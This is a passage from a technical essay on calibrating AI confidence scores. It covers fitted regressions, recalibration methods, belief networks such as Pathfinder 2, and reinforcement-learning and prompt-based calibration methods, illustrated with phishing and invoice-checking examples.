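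They also show that a cautious bound can do harm. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Roughly one baby in 250,000 has the disorder. If the test never gave false positives, she would certainly have had it. The rule of three puts an upper bound of 3 in 13,000 on the false positive rate, and at that rate her probability of having the disorder was only about 2%. Their own estimate of 1 in 14,000, which drew on expert advice, gave 5.3%, so the cautious bound made a serious illness look about a third as likely. A low cap on a phishing score can do similar harm by keeping a dangerous email below the threshold for quarantine.

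All these figures are valid only if the checks are independent and future cases resemble past ones. Three hundred invoices from one supplier may amount to far fewer independent checks, and a new model version can make past results irrelevant. The labels also have to be more accurate than the score they are meant to support. If 1% of them are wrong, even a perfect pipeline will appear to make a mistake in one case out of 100, and the checks can't show that it deserves a score of 0.999.

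## Replacing hand-set adjustments with fitted and tested ones

The simplest repair keeps the signals that the developer chose and lets past outcomes set the amounts. Logistic regression does this by adding up weighted signals in log odds:

log odds that the claim is true = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (log odds of the stated confidence) + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₃*x*₃ + …

Each *x* is 1 if a condition holds, such as a ledger match, and 0 otherwise. Standard software finds the starting value *b*₀ and the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable.

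Stated confidence is one more signal here, with its own weight. In Dai and Wang's tests, GPT-5.2's answers marked 95 were right 85% of the time. With *b*₀ at 0, a weight of about 0.6 would correct for this by reducing odds of 19 to 1 (95%) to just under 6 to 1 (about 85%). If the model already had a ledger match when it stated its confidence, the match adds little information beyond that confidence, so its fitted weight is close to zero and the program doesn't count it twice.

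The same thing happens when two signals overlap. Suppose a developer has the following records for 1,000 emails:

| SPF check | DKIM check | Honest | Phishing | Odds of phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Passed | 640 | 160 | 0.25 |
| Failed | Passed | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Passed | Failed | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Failed | Failed | 70 | 70 | 1 |

Taken alone, an SPF failure has a likelihood ratio of 2.7, because 32% of the phishing emails fail the check and 12% of the honest ones do. The figures for DKIM are identical. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/3 by both ratios gives an email that fails both checks a 0.70 probability of being phishing, but only half of those emails were. Logistic regression on both signals gives the right answer. In bits, the result is:

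log odds = −2 + 1 × (SPF failed) + 1 × (DKIM failed)

Each failure doubles the odds. Fitted without the other, either check would have had a weight of 1.8 bits instead of 1.

Logistic regression can also handle missing results, which Triage Warden penalised by a fixed amount. The developer adds a signal for "attachment scan failed", and its fitted weight can be positive, negative or close to zero. Clues that matter mainly in combination need an extra term. In the diagnosis exercise at McDonnell Douglas, one high reading multiplied the odds of a fault by 2.25, but two high readings raised them from 1/9 to 9, so the term for "both high" multiplies the odds by a further 16.

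In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) fitted logistic regressions to 48 signals computed from the token probabilities in agents' runs, such as how the probabilities changed from step to step. On GPQA science questions, the agents' stated confidence had an ECE of 0.454 and an AUROC of 0.593. A regression that sets the weights of unhelpful signals to zero lowered the ECE to 0.102 and raised the AUROC to 0.706. When trained on 100 to 400 runs, the regression made smaller and less variable errors than neural networks. The method needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

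### Recalibrating a finished score

A developer who doesn't want to rebuild a scoring formula can fit a correction to its output. Platt scaling is logistic regression with the finished score as its only signal:

corrected log odds = *a* + *b* × (log odds of the score)

It has only two numbers to fit, so a few hundred outcomes may be enough if they include a fair number of errors. Temperature scaling fits only *b*, so it can make all scores more extreme or all scores less extreme, but it can't move a score across 0.5.

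Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy doesn't fall as the score rises. It sorts the cases by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher-scoring group is less accurate. Suppose there are 100 answers at each of the scores 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, and 76%, 88% and 84% of them are right. The method assigns 0.76 to the lowest group and 0.86 to the other two. It can correct a curve of almost any shape, but it needs more data because it estimates each level separately. With 50 answers at a level where the true accuracy is 90%, the estimate has a standard error of about four percentage points. If the few highest-scoring answers are all right, isotonic regression gives them a probability of exactly 1, which violates Cromwell's rule.

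Neither method can fix a score that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling with a positive *b* leaves the order of the cases unchanged, and isotonic regression can change it only by adding ties. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tried to predict whether small coding agents would complete their tasks. For one agent writing Python, recalibrated token probabilities had an almost perfect ECE of 0.002 but an AUROC of 0.520. Their Brier score was 0.230, while always stating the agent's success rate of 35.6% would have scored 0.229. A logistic regression on the agent's internal states had a worse ECE (0.040) but a better AUROC (0.784) and Brier score (0.179).

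Temperature scaling had a similar result in Xu and colleagues' tests of search agents. It cut the average ECE from 0.518 to 0.151, but the AUROC stayed near chance at 0.538. The Brier score was 0.249, barely better than the 0.250 from a constant confidence of 0.5.

A fitted correction also goes out of date. In the email example, 25% of the emails were phishing. If the program starts screening all incoming mail and only 5% of it is phishing, an email that fails both checks should get 0.14 instead of 0.50. If phishing and honest emails still fail the checks as often as before, the weights stay correct and only *b*₀ has to change, from −2 to −4.7. A new model version can also change which weights are correct, and then the developer has to refit everything.

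Confidence estimates fitted on one task can be badly calibrated on another. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on a model's internal states to predict whether its answers to TriviaQA questions were right. The classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.019 on TriviaQA but 0.482 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. The model's unadjusted stated confidence had a lower error on CommonsenseQA, at 0.282.

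### Belief networks and Pathfinder 2

Regression weights allow for signals that occur together, but belief networks, which Heckerman and Shortliffe favoured over certainty factors, also represent why they do. A belief network is a diagram with a node for each uncertain fact and an arrow from each fact to those that depend on it directly. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the facts that point to it.

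In Mr. Holmes's network, burglary and earthquake both point to the alarm, which points to the two phone calls, and earthquake also points to the radio report. Applying Bayes' rule to the whole network lowers the probability of a burglary when the radio reports an earthquake, without a special rule for that combination. A phishing detector could likewise have a node for "forwarded by a mailing list" that points to "SPF failed".

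The tables stay small if each fact depends directly on only a few others. If each of ten yes-or-no facts depends directly on at most two others, the network needs at most 40 probabilities, instead of one for each of the 1,024 combinations.

Pathfinder's builders Heckerman and Nathwani compared two versions of the system on 53 cases in which another pathologist had recorded the findings. Pathfinder 1 used simple Bayes, which treats findings as independent given the disease, while Pathfinder 2 used a belief network for the findings. Nathwani, the expert, rated the results without knowing which version had produced them.

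| | Pathfinder 1 | Pathfinder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to build | 48 | 85 |
| Expert's rating, out of 10 | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Best diagnosis chosen, out of 53 | 47 | 50 |
| Average extra harm in micromorts | 340 | 16 |

Drawing the network took about 35 hours, which was most of the extra time. The expert had to supply only 13,736 of the network's 74,854 probabilities because software derived the rest. He had supplied 16,620 for Pathfinder 1. He valued a micromort (a one-in-a-million chance of death) at $20, so the improvement was worth more than $6,000 per patient. At a combined wage of $400 an hour, the extra work paid for itself after three cases.

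Only part of this gain came from the network's correction for related findings. Pathfinder 2's rating was clearly higher in 12 cases, and related findings had occurred together in only three of them. In five, the gain came from better estimates, because the expert found it easier to judge the colour of a cell separately for each cell type than to average over all types in his head. In two, it came from what he had learned since building the first version.

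Nathwani also supplied the probabilities and set the standard for the best diagnosis, so the study measures agreement with him. The builders didn't use the patients' true diseases as the standard because, in a separate study, mistakes in recording the findings had been large enough to hide any difference between the two versions. The difference in harm is also less certain than it looks (significance level 0.08), because a handful of cases accounted for nearly all of it.

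Few developers can get 85 hours of an expert's time, so they may want a language model to draw the network and fill in the tables. Recent results suggest that it could supply some of the numbers. On Michael and colleagues' life-expectancy questions, the reasoning models' probabilities were close to the true values, though the true values come from published tables. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment, a model made up a predictor's accuracy when the prompt didn't include it. A model may therefore be fairly good at estimating how often honest emails in general fail SPF but poor at estimating how often a particular company's emails do.

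Neither experiment had a model draft a whole network, where errors in the arrows matter as well as those in the numbers. A developer can still use a model's draft as a list of possible shared causes to check. Asking the model how often phishing emails and honest emails each fail a check is safer than asking how suspicious a failure is, because the answer to the second question depends on an unstated prior.

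### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Another approach is to change the confidence number that enters the pipeline. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) does this with reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model earns one point for a right answer, minus the squared error of its stated confidence. Xuan and colleagues also tried this reward on search agents. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the model's expected reward is highest when it states *p*. That reward is *p*², so answers that are more likely to be right still earn more.

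This would fail with a logarithmic penalty. An answer with an even chance of being right, honestly reported with a confidence of 0.5, would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0. The squared penalty avoids this problem, but it adds little reward for improvement when accuracy is low. Raising the chance of being right, *p*, from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 if correctness alone counts. This may be why Xuan and colleagues' small agent lost about half its accuracy, while Damani and colleagues' larger model reached 62.1%, compared with 63.0% when trained on correctness alone.

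Bani-Harouni and colleagues could use the logarithmic score safely because their method fixes the answer before training on the confidence. The model then picks a whole number from 0 to 10 as its confidence, and the training rewards only that choice.

DualStake, Xu and colleagues' method for search agents, treats confidence as a bet. The agent states its confidence after its last search and again after its answer. In the simplest case, each stated confidence *c* earns *c* points if the answer is right and loses *c* points if it is wrong. This isn't a proper scoring rule, under which a model would maximise its expected score by stating the true probability. With a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.2 × *c*, so the model earns most by stating the highest confidence. The researchers don't count further changes once confidence falls below 0.1 or rises above 0.9, which limits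 the pull towards extremes but doesn't remove it.

Besides training on recorded runs, Hathidara used the outcomes of whole runs to train an agent's confidence while it acted in ALFWorld.

*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the prompt. A model answers 50 questions from TruthfulQA, states its confidence and receives points under a logarithmic score. The program then puts the record of this game before each new question and adds "Let's think step by step."

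| Method and test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, HotpotQA (trained on) | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| RLCR, six other tests | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Rewarding Doubt, TriviaQA (trained on) | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.586 | 0.859 |
| Rewarding Doubt, CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.543 | 0.639 |
| DualStake, eight question sets | 0.518 | 0.178 | 0.552 | 0.712 |
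| Hathidara, ALFWorld | 0.419 | 0.053–0.115 | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| REHEARSE, three tests and four models | 0.311 | 0.130 | 0.641 | 0.677 |

For RLCR and DualStake, "before" means a model trained only to answer correctly. Hathidara's ranges cover four versions of the reward. His AUROCs cover only the first three steps of each run, where counting steps does not help.

Calibration transfers only partly to new tasks. An ECE of 0.21 is better than 0.46, but confidence and accuracy still differ by about 21 percentage points on average. Rewarding Doubt improved the ranking of answers on CommonsenseQA but did not improve the ECE. It lowered the ECE on medical exam questions from 0.448 to 0.115.

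Some of the gains look smaller when compared with always stating the same confidence. In ALFWorld, only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and much of the training's effect was to lower the agent's average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163. The Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but always stating 5.7% would have scored 0.054. The improvement in ranking is better evidence of learning. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, because the trained agent recognised hard tasks sooner.

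DualStake's average Brier score was 0.220 (lower is better). A constant confidence equal to its overall accuracy would have scored 0.234, but a separate constant for each question set would have scored 0.211. A developer who knew the agent's accuracy on each kind of question could have matched DualStake's trained confidence without training.

Most of REHEARSE's benefit comes from instructing the model to reason step by step. That instruction alone lowered the ECE to 0.166 and gave a higher AUROC than the full method, 0.692. The game record alone lowered the ECE only to 0.279. For o3-mini, the strongest model in the test, the full method reduced the AUROC from 0.720 to 0.684. Scoring the game requires the correct answers that come with TruthfulQA, although Fang and colleagues describe the method as needing no labelled calibration data.

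A linear score favours extreme confidence, as DualStake's bet does, but replacing the game's logarithmic score with a linear one changed the expected calibration error (ECE) by only 0.011 on average. The record of right and wrong answers therefore probably matters more than the points.

The four methods that retrain a model also require access to its weights, and their main results are for models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. A developer who uses a commercial model through its provider can adopt REHEARSE or fit a correction to the number the model already gives.

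### Testing a boost by removing it

Any adjustment, whether hand-set or fitted, should have to earn its place. A developer can test a boost in three steps:

1. Set aside logged cases with known outcomes that played no part in choosing the amounts, preferably more recent ones.
2. Score them with the boost, without it, with the model's raw stated confidence, and with a constant equal to the average accuracy in earlier cases.
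3. Compare the ECE and Brier score, the AUROC, and the total cost of the decisions that each version would have made.

If the boost improves only the ECE, recalibration can make the same improvement more simply. If the whole pipeline has no better Brier score than the constant forecast, its adjustments aren't helping, whatever its ECE. For agents that take many steps, the comparison should also include the number of steps as a predictor, since it predicted success in ALFWorld better than the agents' own forecasts.

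A boost changes the cost only in cases where it moves the score across the threshold. In the invoice program, a wrongly rejected invoice costs $900 and a double payment costs $100. Suppose removing the boost for a ledger match changes the decision in 60 of 1,000 cases, and the company had already paid 51 of those 60 invoices. With the boost, the program wrongly rejects nine invoices, which costs $8,100. Without it, the program misses 51 double payments, which costs $5,100. The boost therefore costs $3,000 more, even though it is right in 85% of the cases it changes, because it has to be right in 90% to break even.

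Sixty cases are too few to settle the matter, because the gap between 85% and 90% is only about one standard error. Costs are often the noisiest of the three measures. Pathfinder 2's advantage was clear in the expert's ratings (p = 0.007) but much less clear in the harm to patients. However, a rating difference of 0.95 points could not show whether 37 more hours of work were worthwhile. Heckerman and Nathwani therefore used both measures, and examined the cases where the two versions differed most to find out why.

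Steps from the same run share an outcome, so the developer should count 50 steps from one run as one case when estimating the test's margin of error. If two signals overlap, removing either one may change little because the other provides much of the same information, so the developer should also test removing both together.

### When few outcomes are known

The number of errors, rather than the total number of cases, usually limits a fit. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten examples of the rarer outcome per fitted weight. If 5% of a pipeline's answers are wrong, fitting four weights would take about 40 errors, and so about 800 labelled cases.

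A developer who has no outcomes yet can set small weights in log odds by judgement and use the score to order a review queue instead of triggering actions. The program should log each signal separately, along with the model's raw confidence, because nobody can work out from a total of 0.95 which signals produced it. The developer can then use the first few dozen outcomes to correct the starting value *b*₀, and the next hundred or so to correct the weight on stated confidence. Isotonic regression and separate weights for many signals can wait until there are more outcomes.

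Reviewers also have to check some cases that the program would have handled alone. If they check every low-scoring case and a random 5% of the high-scoring ones, each high-scoring case they check should count 20 times in the fit. Otherwise, the fit will give too much weight to low-scoring cases.

The hand-set values can still be useful during this period. Ridge regression, a version of the method for small samples, normally pulls every weight towards zero. A developer can make it pull the weights towards the hand-set values instead, so that those values dominate at first and lose influence as outcomes accumulate.
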